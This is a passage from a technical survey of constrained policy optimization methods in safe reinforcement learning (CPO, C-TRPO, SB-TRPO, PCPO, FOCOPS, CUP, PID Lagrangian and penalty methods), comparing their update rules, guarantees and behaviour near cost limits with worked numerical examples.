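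The researchers also ran CPO on both ant tasks without cost shaping and measured the true cost $C$. The unshaped version came close to meeting the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess. The curves in the main comparison instead show the shaped cost $C^+$ in every task except Point-Gather. The shaped cost is a fair test of whether each algorithm controls the quantity it constrains, but it does not directly measure time spent in unsafe states.

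The reward and cost advantages both come from an estimator with a parameter between 0 and 1 that had to be set carefully. Lower values rely more on the value network and less on observed totals. For the ant and the humanoid, setting this parameter to 1 for the cost led to large overestimates of the cost gradient, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. The researchers tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and chose 0.5.

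The two-parameter example suggests how overestimating $b$ can be dangerous. If $c=+0.1$ and the estimate of $b$ is twice its true size, CPO moves the first parameter by only −0.05. The estimated cost is then at the limit, but half of the actual excess remains.

These results made a good but limited case for CPO in 2017. The researchers designed the tasks themselves, and they chose the primal-dual baseline's constant learning rate from just two values, 0.001 and 0.01. A better-tuned multiplier might have followed the cost more closely. Achiam (2021) reprinted the experiments in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but warned that the comparison was complicated and reported that later benchmark results contradicted it. *KFCPO* (2025) acknowledges CPO's failures on such benchmarks, but still credits it with stronger theoretical guarantees than Lagrangian methods. Researchers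 continue to build on CPO's subproblem, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

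## Trust regions reshaped to keep policies safe

CPO's trust region has the same shape whether the policy is far below the cost limit or right at it. The limit is a separate constraint, and steps often end exactly on it, so a small error can violate it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Nikola Milosevic, Johannes Müller and Nico Scherf, ICML 2025) instead builds the cost limit into the distance between policies. In its method, constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), a policy close to the limit counts as far away and one beyond it as infinitely far. The trust region then contains only feasible policies, so the update needs no separate cost constraint.

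### A distance that becomes infinite at the limit

The theory behind C-TRPO describes a policy by its occupancy measure, $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\rho^\pi(s)\,\pi(a|s)$, the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Return and cost are both linear in this quantity. In a finite problem, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces, and the cost limit removes the part of it on one side of a plane. The constrained problem is therefore a linear program in these variables, although it is non-convex in the action probabilities. In the two-junction example, averaging the probabilities of the policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gave a cost of 0.25. Averaging their occupancy measures is equivalent to choosing one of the two policies by a coin toss at the start, which has zero cost.

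Any strictly convex function $\Phi$ on this polytope yields a measure of distance called a Bregman divergence:

$$D_\Phi(x\,\|\,y)=\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)-\nabla\Phi(y)^\top(x-y).$$

This is the gap at $x$ between $\Phi$ and its tangent at $y$. The function $\Phi$ is the mirror function. TRPO's average KL divergence comes from the mirror function $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)$, the negative conditional entropy. C-TRPO adds a barrier on the constraint margin:

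$$\Phi_C(\rho_\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)+\beta\,\phi\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The parameter $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the barrier, and $\phi$ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the margin falls to zero. Two candidates are $\phi(u)=-\log u$ and $\phi(u)=u\log u$. With several costs, each adds its own barrier term.

Let $u_k$ be the current policy's margin and $u$ the new policy's. The resulting divergence is

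$$D_C(\pi_k\|\pi)=\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)+\beta\,\big[\phi(u_k)-\phi(u)-\phi'(u)(u_k-u)\big].$$

With the logarithmic barrier, the bracket equals $u_k/u-1-\log(u_k/u)$. It is zero if the margin doesn't change, 0.31 if the margin falls from 10 to 5, and 6.7 if it falls from 10 to 1. It goes to infinity as $u$ approaches zero, so a trust region of any finite size $\delta$ excludes every policy on or beyond the limit. At the usual $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, the trust region excludes even a step that halves the margin.

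### The surrogate used in practice

This exact divergence depends on the new policy's true cost, which the agent cannot know before running the policy. C-TRPO substitutes the surrogate. Let $a=L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the predicted change in cost. The practical divergence is

$$\bar D_C(\pi\|\pi_k)=\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)+\beta\,\big[\phi(u_k-a)-\phi(u_k)+\phi'(u_k)\,a\big],$$

and it is infinite whenever the predicted margin $u_k-a$ is negative. The formula also swaps the order of the two policies. The exact and practical versions agree to second order around the current policy, so they lead to the same step once the algorithm has made its quadratic approximation.

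The researchers used $u\log u$ in their experiments because it performed better than the logarithm. The two barriers restrict the policy quite differently. The table shows the largest predicted rise in cost each allows in a single step, for $\delta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, if the barrier term uses up the whole trust region.

| Current margin | Largest rise with $-\log u$ | Largest rise with $u\log u$ |
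|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |

With the logarithm, a step can always use up to 13.5% of the margin, whatever units the cost is measured in. With $u\log u$, the permitted share grows as the margin shrinks, and at a margin of 0.01 a step can use all of it. This is because the $u\log u$ term stays finite at the limit when the order of the policies is swapped, so only the rule that the divergence is infinite beyond the limit keeps the policy within it. A margin of 0.01 is negligible against a limit of 25, so the difference matters little in ordinary use, but it would matter if cost were measured on a much smaller scale.

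C-TRPO computes its step with TRPO's formula, replacing the Fisher matrix $H$ with

$$H_C=H+\beta\,\phi''(u_k)\,b\,b^\top,$$

where $b$ is again the gradient of the cost. The extra term makes the metric stiffer in the direction that changes the cost. Its effect on the step follows from the standard formula for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change. With $\tau=\beta\phi''(u_k)$, and with $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$ as in CPO's subproblem,

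$$H_C^{-1}g=H^{-1}(g-\nu b),\qquad \nu=\frac{\tau r}{1+\tau s}.$$

CPO and primal-dual methods move along directions of this form too, so the three approaches differ mainly in how they choose $\nu$. C-TRPO derives it from the margin. For $u\log u$, $\phi''(u_k)=1/u_k$, so when the margin is large, $\nu$ is close to zero and the step is nearly the TRPO step. As the margin shrinks, $\nu$ approaches $r/s$, the value at which the predicted cost does not change, and the policy moves along the limit. CPO's multiplier, by contrast, stays at zero until the TRPO step would break the linearised limit.

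The stiffness also limits decreases in cost. If raising the return would also lower the cost, $r$ and $\nu$ are both negative, and C-TRPO lowers the cost by less than TRPO would in a step of the same length. Near the limit, C-TRPO therefore improves safety by less than it could have without giving up any reward.

As $\beta$ falls to zero, C-TRPO's update approaches CPO's only if the algorithm solves the surrogate problem exactly. In the quadratic version, $\tau$ also goes to zero, so the update direction approaches TRPO's instead. Only the line search, which rejects steps with infinite divergence, then enforces the cost limit. The researchers recommend $\beta=1$. Higher values reduced the return, partly because estimates of the barrier term are noisier than estimates of the KL divergence. C-TRPO takes no more computation than CPO, since it has one quadratic constraint instead of a quadratic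 and a linear one.

### Recovery and hysteresis

C-TRPO's divergence is undefined when the current policy is infeasible, which can happen because of estimation errors or an unsafe initial policy. In that case, C-TRPO takes recovery steps, as CPO does, using the ordinary KL divergence to measure distance.

If reward steps resumed as soon as the cost fell below the limit, the policy would restart with almost no margin and a very thin trust region, where it could get stuck. C-TRPO avoids this with hysteresis. Once recovery begins, it keeps reducing the cost until it reaches a lower threshold, set to 80% of the limit in the experiments. With a limit of 25, a policy whose cost rises to 26 must bring it down to 20 before reward steps resume. After that, the cost can be anywhere below 25.

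Hysteresis is a simple addition that would help other methods too, so the researchers ran CPO and C-TRPO with and without it to see how much of C-TRPO's advantage it explained. Hysteresis made both methods safer and slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the reshaped trust region accounts for part of the advantage.

### Which guarantees survive estimation

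*Embedding Safety into RL* claims that C-TRPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. This guarantee applies to the exact trust region, and it requires a feasible starting policy and the true cost of every candidate policy.

The convergence theory goes a step further from practice and studies the limit of infinitely small updates. In that limit C-TRPO becomes a natural-gradient method, the constrained natural policy gradient (C-NPG), which follows

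$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=G_C(\theta)^{+}\,\nabla J(\pi_\theta),$$

where $G_C$ is the exact counterpart of $H_C$ and the superscript denotes a pseudo-inverse, which also works when the matrix is singular. The researchers prove two results. A policy that starts feasible stays feasible for all time, and the return converges to the highest value that any feasible policy can achieve. If several policies are optimal, the flow picks the one closest to the starting policy in the constrained divergence, and this policy sits exactly on as few cost limits as optimality permits.

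The proof moves to occupancy measures, where the problem is a linear program and general theorems about gradient flows on convex sets apply. Four conditions make this possible:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- every policy visits every state with positive probability;
- the gradients are exact;
- the parametrisation is regular, meaning that it can represent every policy and that its Jacobian has full rank everywhere.

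The global convergence result requires a regular policy parametrization, such as a table with one softmax per state. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units on a continuous state space is not regular because it cannot represent every policy, so the result motivates the method but does not guarantee global convergence for such a network.

For the practical update, what remains is a bound like CPO's:

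$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi_{k+1})+\frac{\sqrt{2\,(\delta-\beta\bar D_\phi)}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\bar D_\phi$ is the barrier term of the step taken. Whatever the barrier uses up is no longer available to the KL divergence, so the bound is never looser than CPO's. The improvement is modest. If the barrier takes half of $\delta$, CPO's permitted excess of about 1,400 falls to about 990, still far above the largest total cost possible.

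Noise in the margin does more damage in practice. Suppose a batch contains 20 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the average cost is then 6.7, so an estimated margin of 5 could easily belong to an infeasible policy. In one experiment, when researchers added random noise to a simulated ant's cost-value estimates, the ant's cost regret rose with the amount of noise, while its return fell only slightly.

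### The argument about bias

Barrier penalties are much older than C-TRPO. They are usually added to the objective, giving $J(\pi)+\beta\log(d-J_C(\pi))$ to maximise. The C-TRPO researchers object that this changes the problem's solution. Suppose each extra hazard step earns the robot one unit of return, so that the best feasible policy averages exactly $d=25$ hazard steps. The penalised objective peaks when the margin $d-J_C(\pi)$ equals $\beta$, because there the gain in return from a small increase in cost equals the loss from the barrier. The peak is therefore at 24 steps with $\beta=1$ and 20 with $\beta=5$, and more training doesn't close the gap.

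C-TRPO's barrier measures the change from the current policy, so it is zero when the policy doesn't change. It limits how fast the policy moves without changing the solution it moves towards. In the same example, a logarithmic barrier with $\beta=1$ lets each update use up to 13.5% of the remaining margin. If the policy's cost starts at zero, it can be within 0.25 of the limit after 32 updates and keep approaching the limit without crossing it.

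This argument works against a smooth barrier with a fixed weight, but not against every penalty. Classical interior-point methods remove the bias by gradually reducing the weight. A hinge penalty, proportional to $\max(0,J_C(\pi)-d)$, has no bias in a convex problem if its coefficient is large enough. The follow-up paper to C-TRPO relies on this fact.

### Following the central path with a penalty

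The central path is the set of solutions that an interior-point method passes through as it weakens its barrier. C-NPG follows such a path. At time $t$, its policy maximises the return minus $1/t$ times the divergence from the starting policy. The policy stays near its start early in training and comes close to the constraint limit only late. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that this helps reward as well as safety. With a neural network, the boundary of the feasible set is curved, and a policy that reaches it early may settle at a poor local optimum or oscillate around the limit.

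Their method, C3PO, also addresses two weaknesses of C-TRPO that they acknowledge: TRPO-style updates scale poorly, and the barrier is undefined for infeasible policies. C3PO builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a cheaper relative of TRPO that clips the probability ratios between the old and new policies and takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches. It solves approximately

$$\max_\pi\; L_{\pi_k}(\pi)-\kappa\,\max\big(0,\;a-\min(u_k,\,w\,u_k)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)\le\delta,$$

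where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and $\kappa$ is the penalty coefficient. The experiments used $w=0.05$ and $\kappa=30$. While the policy is feasible, the predicted cost can rise by 5% of the margin without penalty. As the margin shrinks, so does this allowance, which gives the same gradual approach as C-TRPO's barrier. When the policy is infeasible, $u_k$ is negative and the minimum selects $u_k$ itself, so the penalty applies until the update has removed the entire predicted violation. At a cost of 30 against a limit of 25, the whole excess of 5 has to go. The reward remains in the objective throughout, and C3PO has no recovery phase.

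Milosevic and colleagues prove that the hinge penalty gives the same solutions as a hard constraint on the logarithmic barrier if $\kappa$ is large enough and the predicted cost rises by less than the margin. Setting $w=0.05$ corresponds to a barrier limit of about 0.0013. The proof treats the update as a convex problem over policies, but the problem is no longer convex once a network represents the policy. Nobody knows the required $\kappa$ beforehand, and if it is too small, the optimiser can violate the constraint when doing so gains enough reward.

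The evidence for the reward argument is thin. The workshop paper supports it with learning curves from tasks that the researchers describe as hand-picked, and C3PO finished well over the cost limit on two of the eight tasks. Staying away from the limit early in training may help, but these experiments do not separate that effect from the other differences between the algorithms.

### A fixed fraction of the best cost reduction

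C-TRPO requires policies whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Costs are never negative, so no such policy exists when the limit is zero. Yet zero is the natural limit if every unit of cost is a collision. An expected total cost of zero means that the agent almost surely never enters an unsafe state, so the CMDP constraint then matches the strictest meaning of safety.

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, show why the existing methods do badly in this setting. In the two-junction example, the cost is $p_1p_2$. If the reward lies on the short way at the first junction, the ideal policy goes the short way there and the long way at the second. A finite KL limit never lets a probability reach exactly zero, so the cost stays positive and CPO remains in recovery. Each recovery step lowers the cost as fast as possible by lowering both probabilities, so the robot learns to avoid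 the rewarding short way at the first junction as well as the short way at the second. Kanwar and colleagues prove for a small problem with this structure that CPO never raises the probability of the first action above its starting value.

Their alternative, safety-biased TRPO (SB-TRPO), never demands feasibility from a single step. In its ideal form, the algorithm finds the lowest cost $c^*$ that any policy in the trust region can reach, and then solves

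$$\max_\pi\;J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_k)-\omega\,\big(J_C(\pi_k)-c^*\big),\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)\le\delta.$$

The safety bias $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the best available cost reduction that the step must achieve. (The paper writes it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to C-TRPO's barrier strength.) The problem always has a solution, since the lowest-cost policy in the region satisfies the constraint. All experiments used $\omega=0.75$.

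The practical algorithm uses conjugate gradients to compute the TRPO step $\Delta_r$ and the recovery step $\Delta_c$, and takes a weighted average of the two,

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_r+\mu\,\Delta_c,$$

with the smallest weight $\mu$ that secures the required fraction of the linearised cost reduction. Since both steps lie inside the ellipsoid, so does any average of them.

The weight depends only on how far the two gradients conflict. Let $\psi$ be the angle between the reward gradient and the cost gradient, measured with the inverse Fisher matrix, so that $\cos\psi=r/\sqrt{qs}$ in the notation of CPO's subproblem. Substituting the two steps gives

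$$\mu=\frac{\cos\psi+\omega}{1+\cos\psi}\quad\text{if }\cos\psi>-\omega,\qquad\text{and }\mu=0\text{ otherwise.}$$

In the first case, the predicted change in return is $1-\omega-\cos\psi$ times the gain from the TRPO step. At an angle of 0°, any step that raises the return also raises the cost, while at 180° any such step lowers it. The last column of the table gives the best change in return that any step in the trust region could achieve with the same reduction in cost.

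| Angle between gradients | Weight on the cost step | Change in return, relative to TRPO's gain | Best possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139° or more | 0 | +100% | +100% |
| 120° | 0.50 | +75% | +95% |
| 90° | 0.75 | +25% | +66% |
| 75.5° | 0.80 | 0 | +45% |
| 60° | 0.83 | −25% | +20% |
| 0° | 0.88 | −75% | −75% |

When the gradients conflict moderately, averaging the two steps loses much of the possible gain. With orthogonal gradients, it achieves 25% of TRPO's gain, although 66% was possible, because the average of two steps on the edge of the ellipsoid falls inside it and leaves part of the trust region unused. At 60°, it also gains less return than an exact solution would. Kanwar and colleagues derive the exact solution but consider it numerically fragile when the Fisher matrix is large or ill-conditioned. CPO's closed form uses the same quantities, so a more careful implementation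 might recover some of the loss.

### What SB-TRPO guarantees

The theorem for the practical update says that, for some sufficiently small multiple of the step $\Delta$:

1. the cost falls, if the cost gradient is not zero;
2. the return does not fall, if $\omega<1$, the reward gradient is not zero, and the recovery step does not lower the return to first order.

The last condition means that the angle in the table is at least 90°. This is sufficient but not necessary, since with $\omega=0.75$ the predicted return still rises at angles down to 75.5°. Below that angle, SB-TRPO gives up return to reduce cost, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the reward.

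Both parts assume exact gradients, and neither gives an upper bound for the multiple. The algorithm shortens the step until the estimated divergence is within its limit and the surrogate cost is no higher than before, but it does not check that the step still achieves 75% of the best reduction. If the line search halves the step, the reduction also falls by roughly half.

A second theorem shows that, in a finite problem, the ideal update converges to the lowest cost that any policy can achieve. With $\omega<1$, the return also converges to the best value among the policies with that cost. Intermediate policies may be infeasible, so the theorem guarantees safety only at the end of training. SB-TRPO is also no substitute for CPO under a cost limit of 25, because it cannot use a positive limit and keeps giving up reward to reduce cost even when the average cost is already 10.

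SB-TRPO has the opposite problem inside the safe set. If a batch contains no unsafe steps, the estimated cost gradient and $\mu$ are both zero, so SB-TRPO takes a plain TRPO step, however close the policy is to the unsafe region. In one test task, a car driving in a circle, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes drifted back into violations before recovering. Kanwar and colleagues attribute this to the missing notion of distance from the unsafe region, which a barrier supplies.

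They also measured the angle between each method's updates and the reward gradient. In the car task, this angle was mostly 60° to 70° for SB-TRPO but around or above 90° for CPO and C-TRPO, which suggests that the latter two spent much of their training in recovery. This is expected of C-TRPO when the limit is zero, and it doesn't show how the method would perform with a higher limit. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and the researchers recommend pairing SB-TRPO with safeguards at deployment.

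### Steering away from an unsafe policy

C-TRPO and SB-TRPO both measure danger by the expected cost and its gradient. *Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, introduces sTRPO, which trains a second, unsafe policy to estimate the high-risk regions of policy space. The trust-region update then reduces the overlap between the agent's action distribution and the unsafe policy's. A combined advantage, computed with generalized advantage estimation, provides local signals about return and safety. The same estimator needed careful tuning in CPO's experiments.

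An unsafe policy can carry more information than a single margin, because two policies with the same expected cost may differ in which dangerous actions they are close to taking. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train the unsafe policy in simulation, where violations do no harm. However, the exclusion does not protect a robot from hazards that the simulator left out or ways of failing that the unsafe policy never learned.

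The paper claims monotonic improvement in both reward and safety, and bounds on the worst-case loss of safety in each iteration. The second claim is weaker, since a bound on the loss still allows some loss. The first cannot hold unconditionally, because no small step both raises the return and lowers the cost when the reward and cost gradients point in exactly the same direction. The paper reports fewer violations than seven other methods at a competitive return, which is promising, but these results come from a single workshop paper.

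### Far from the limit, near it and beyond it

The methods that use expected cost differ most clearly in how they respond to the policy's position relative to the cost limit. In SB-TRPO the limit is zero, so a policy cannot be far below it.

| Method | Far below the limit | Just below it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | TRPO step | May move right up to the limit in one step | Repairs the violation and seeks reward if the limit is within reach; otherwise only lowers cost |
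| C-TRPO | Close to the TRPO step | Turns parallel to the limit | Only lowers cost, until it reaches 80% of the limit |
| C3PO | PPO-style step with a free rise in cost of 5% of the margin | The free rise shrinks with the margin | Seeks reward, with a penalty on any excess that remains |
| SB-TRPO | No equivalent | TRPO step once the batch shows no cost | Lowers cost by a fixed fraction of the best reduction and uses the rest of the step for reward |

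C-TRPO is the most conservative of these methods when the cost is just below a positive limit, but it is less flexible than CPO when the cost is just above one. At a cost of 25.5 against a limit of 25, CPO can often correct the excess and gain reward in the same update, whereas C-TRPO stops optimizing reward until the cost falls to 20. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the noise in the cost estimate. If the estimate of 25.5 could be wrong by 5 either way, a correction that aims exactly at 25 will leave the policy infeasible about half the time, and reducing the cost to 20 provides a margin for that error.

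## Cheaper updates: projections, first-order steps, multipliers and penalties

CPO and C-TRPO do extra work on every step to keep the predicted cost within the limit, but much of that precision is wasted if the measured cost can be wrong by five hazard steps. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) identify three sources of error in a CPO update in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*: the sampled trajectories, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the conjugate-gradient estimate of $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. They argue that a simpler update can remove the last two and earn more reward. Other researchers drop the constrained subproblem and use a multiplier or a penalty to bring the cost down over many updates.

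Like CPO and C-TRPO, most of these methods update the policy along some version of $g-\nu b$ and differ mainly in how they set the weight $\nu$.

### PCPO: a reward step, then a projection

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) splits the CPO step in two. As Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe it, the algorithm first takes the TRPO step and ignores the cost. If the result breaks the linearised limit, the algorithm moves to the nearest point that satisfies it. In the notation of CPO's subproblem, the whole update is

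$$x=t\,H^{-1}g-\max\Big(0,\;\frac{t\,b^\top H^{-1}g+c}{b^\top L^{-1}b}\Big)L^{-1}b,\qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}.$$

The matrix $L$ defines "nearest" as the smallest KL divergence when $L=H$, and as the smallest Euclidean distance between parameters when $L$ is the identity matrix.

This formula replaces CPO's four cases, its line search and its recovery step. It saves little computation, because PCPO still needs conjugate gradients for $H^{-1}g$, and for $H^{-1}b$ too unless $L$ is the identity. The two-parameter example from CPO shows how the steps differ:

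| $c$ | CPO step | PCPO step | Change in return, CPO | Change in return, PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | (0.141, 0.141) | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | +0.283 |
| −0.05 | (0.050, 0.194) | (0.050, 0.141) | +0.244 | +0.191 |
| +0.10 | (−0.100, 0.173) | (−0.100, 0.141) | +0.073 | +0.041 |
| +0.30 | (−0.200, 0) | (−0.300, 0.141) | −0.200 | −0.159 |

In the middle two rows, PCPO gains less return because the projection shortens the step and leaves part of the trust region unused. In the last row, PCPO reaches the limit in one update, which CPO cannot do, but only by leaving the trust region. Its step has a divergence of 0.055, which exceeds the $\delta$ of 0.02.

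When PCPO starts from a feasible policy, its bounds on return and cost are the same as CPO's. When it starts from an infeasible one, $\delta$ in the cost bound becomes $\delta+c^2/(2s)$, where the second term is the divergence needed to reach the linearised limit. A large violation therefore leads to a long step, on which the surrogate is less reliable. The bound on return for an infeasible start can't hold as printed, because it omits the return lost in the projection. For example, if reward and cost are the same quantity and $\gamma$ is close to zero, the bound allows almost no loss of return, but meeting the cost limit must lower the return by the whole violation.

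Yang and colleagues report fewer constraint violations for PCPO than for CPO on tasks that include Circle and Gather from the CPO paper. They set $\delta$ to $10^{-4}$ for every method, a hundredth of the value in the CPO paper. A CPO recovery step can then move only a tenth as far, while PCPO can still return to the constraint limit in one step, so the setting probably favoured PCPO.

The choice of $L$ also affects where PCPO stops. Suppose the policy is exactly at the limit, with $H=\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,4)$. The TRPO step points along $H^{-1}g=(1,1)$, the same direction as $b$, so projecting by ordinary distance cancels it and the policy does not move. Moving along $(-1,1)$ would raise the return without changing the linearised cost, and PCPO moves in that direction when $L=H$. PCPO with ordinary distance can therefore stop at a point that is not a KKT point. It satisfied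 the constraints better in the experiments, however, which Yang and colleagues attribute to errors in the Fisher matrix that can make the direction of the $L=H$ projection inaccurate.

### FOCOPS: solve for the ideal policy, then fit the network

First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS) needs no Fisher matrix. It begins by treating the probability of every action in every state as a free variable, as if there were no network. CPO's subproblem is convex in these variables, since the surrogate return and surrogate cost are linear in them and the KL divergence is convex. If the current policy is feasible, the solution is

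$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are the multipliers for the trust region and the cost, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast has a reward advantage and a cost advantage of 1, and driving slowly has −1 for both. With $\lambda=1.5$ and a cost multiplier of zero, the ideal policy drives fast with probability 0.79. Raising the multiplier to 0.5, 1 and 2 lowers this probability to 0.66, 0.5 and 0.21, respectively.

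A network usually can't represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS trains the network to minimise its divergence from $\pi^*$ at the sampled states. That divergence expands to

$$D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)=D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A-\nu A_C\big]+\log Z(s).$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so the fit does not require computing $Z(s)$, which would often mean evaluating a high-dimensional integral. The remaining objective is the surrogate return minus the cost weighted by its multiplier, with a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It is easy to optimise with ordinary gradient steps.

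However, finding the exact multipliers would require $Z(s)$, so Zhang and colleagues fix $\lambda$ and adjust $\nu$ with the ordinary multiplier update, capping $\nu$ at a maximum. The exact derivative for $\nu$ also includes the predicted change in cost under $\pi^*$, but they set this term to zero because the new policy is close to the old one. Unlike CPO, which uses this prediction to choose its multiplier, FOCOPS therefore cannot anticipate that the next step will raise the cost.

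The bound from CPO's Proposition 2 holds for the ideal policy $\pi^*$, computed with exact multipliers from a feasible start, but does not cover the network after a few minibatch steps. FOCOPS guards against large changes by ignoring sampled states where the divergence exceeds $\delta$ and ending the update when the average divergence does, but neither check involves the cost. FOCOPS has no separate recovery step for infeasible policies and relies on the rising cost multiplier instead. This was enough in the two tasks where training started from an infeasible policy.

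### CUP: projection without linearisation

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, object that CPO and PCPO offer no theory of the error introduced by their convex approximations. Their algorithm, CUP, also improves the policy and then projects it, but works with the surrogates directly:

$$\pi_{k+\frac12}=\arg\max_\pi\;L_{\pi_k}(\pi)-\alpha_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)},$$

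$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_\pi\;D\big(\pi,\pi_{k+\frac12}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L^C_{\pi_k}(\pi)+\beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)}\le d.$$

The square-root penalties resemble those in CPO's guaranteed update, but the designer can choose weights small enough to allow useful steps. CUP solves the projection approximately, using gradient descent on the policy and gradient ascent on a multiplier. It therefore avoids the Fisher matrix and the linearisation, but it has to run a second optimisation, and an inaccurate multiplier makes the projection inaccurate.

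CUP's theory covers generalized advantage estimation, whose parameter, here called $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}$, needed careful tuning in CPO's experiments. Practical implementations use this estimator, while CPO's theorem assumes exact advantages. Yang and colleagues present their bound as a refinement that contains CPO's as the special case $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=0$. For other values, simplifying their formula shows that the coefficient in front of the total variation is CPO's multiplied by

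$$(1-\lambda_{\text{GAE}})\big(1+\gamma\lambda_{\text{GAE}}(N-1)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=0.95$, this factor is below 1 only if there are 21 states or fewer. For a robot with continuous states, it is infinite. The result extends the theory to a realistic estimator, but it does not give a tighter bound for realistic tasks.

The theorem for the full algorithm has another problem. As printed, it allows the cost to exceed its limit by an amount that goes to zero as $\beta_k$ does, although a smaller $\beta_k$ makes the projection less conservative. In the two-junction example with $p=0.1$ and a limit of 0.1, a projection with $\beta_k=0$ would allow $p'=0.55$, where the surrogate cost is exactly 0.1 but the true cost is 0.30.

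### Why a multiplier lags and overshoots

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are primal-dual methods that use PPO or TRPO for the policy update. They take hardly any more computation than ordinary training, but the expected cost tends to swing back and forth across the limit.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose the robot starts at 10 hazard steps per episode with a limit of 25, and the multiplier $\nu$ starts at zero with a learning rate of 0.02. Each policy update changes the number of hazard steps per episode by $5(1-\nu)$, so the number is steady when $\nu = 1$. The second and third columns of the table show the result. The last two columns add a correction proportional to the current excess over the limit, with a coefficient of 0.1.

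| Update | Cost, multiplier only | Price | Cost, with proportional term | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 41 | 1.2 | 31 | 1.2 |
| 13 | 24 | 2.0 | 27 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 9 | 0.8 | 25 | 1.0 |

Used alone, the multiplier is still only 0.1 when the cost reaches 30, and it passes 1 when the cost peaks. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit of 25, so it is highest just as the cost returns to that limit and the extra pressure is no longer needed. The cost then falls to 9, the multiplier drops, and the cycle starts again, with nothing in the update rule to damp it.

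The learning rate also sets a lower bound on the cost regret, because the multiplier can reach 1 only after the excesses add up to at least $1/0.02=50$ hazard steps. A higher learning rate lowers this bound but makes the multiplier more sensitive to noise in the measured cost.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated this as a control problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). A PID controller, common in industrial machinery, combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative response to an error. With $e_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ for the current excess, the price becomes

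$$\nu_k=\max\big(0,\;I_k+K_P\,e_k+K_D\,(e_k-e_{k-1})\big),$$

where $I_k$ is the ordinary multiplier, the running sum of past excesses.

The proportional term $K_Pe_k$ raises the multiplier as soon as a violation appears, and this increase shrinks as the cost falls, which damps the cycle. In the example, the cost peaks at 32 instead of 41 and then settles at the limit. But the proportional term is zero at the limit, so the integral still has to reach 1, and the excesses still add up to about 50.

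The derivative term responds to the cost's rate of change and can raise the multiplier before a violation. With $K_D=0.1$, the multiplier becomes positive when the cost reaches 25, one update earlier than without the term, and the peak cost falls to 31. But the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either one. If each cost estimate has a standard error of 6.7, as with 20 episodes in the earlier example, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 9.5. The derivative term then adds random changes of about 0.95 to a multiplier that should be 1.

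In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that PID control met the limit quickly when training a simulated ant but oscillated on more complex tasks. They attribute the oscillation to gains that suit conventional control systems. A neural policy's response to a given multiplier is highly non-linear and changes during training, so gains that work early on may over-correct later.

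### Fixed penalties: P3O and IPO

A penalty sets the weight on cost directly from the predicted cost, so the weight does not depend on its earlier values and cannot lag the way a multiplier can. Penalized proximal policy optimization (P3O) subtracts the hinge penalty $\kappa\max(0,e)$ from PPO's objective, where $e$ is the predicted excess over the limit. The weight is therefore zero below the limit and $\kappa$ above it. C3PO later used the same kind of penalty but started it before the limit.

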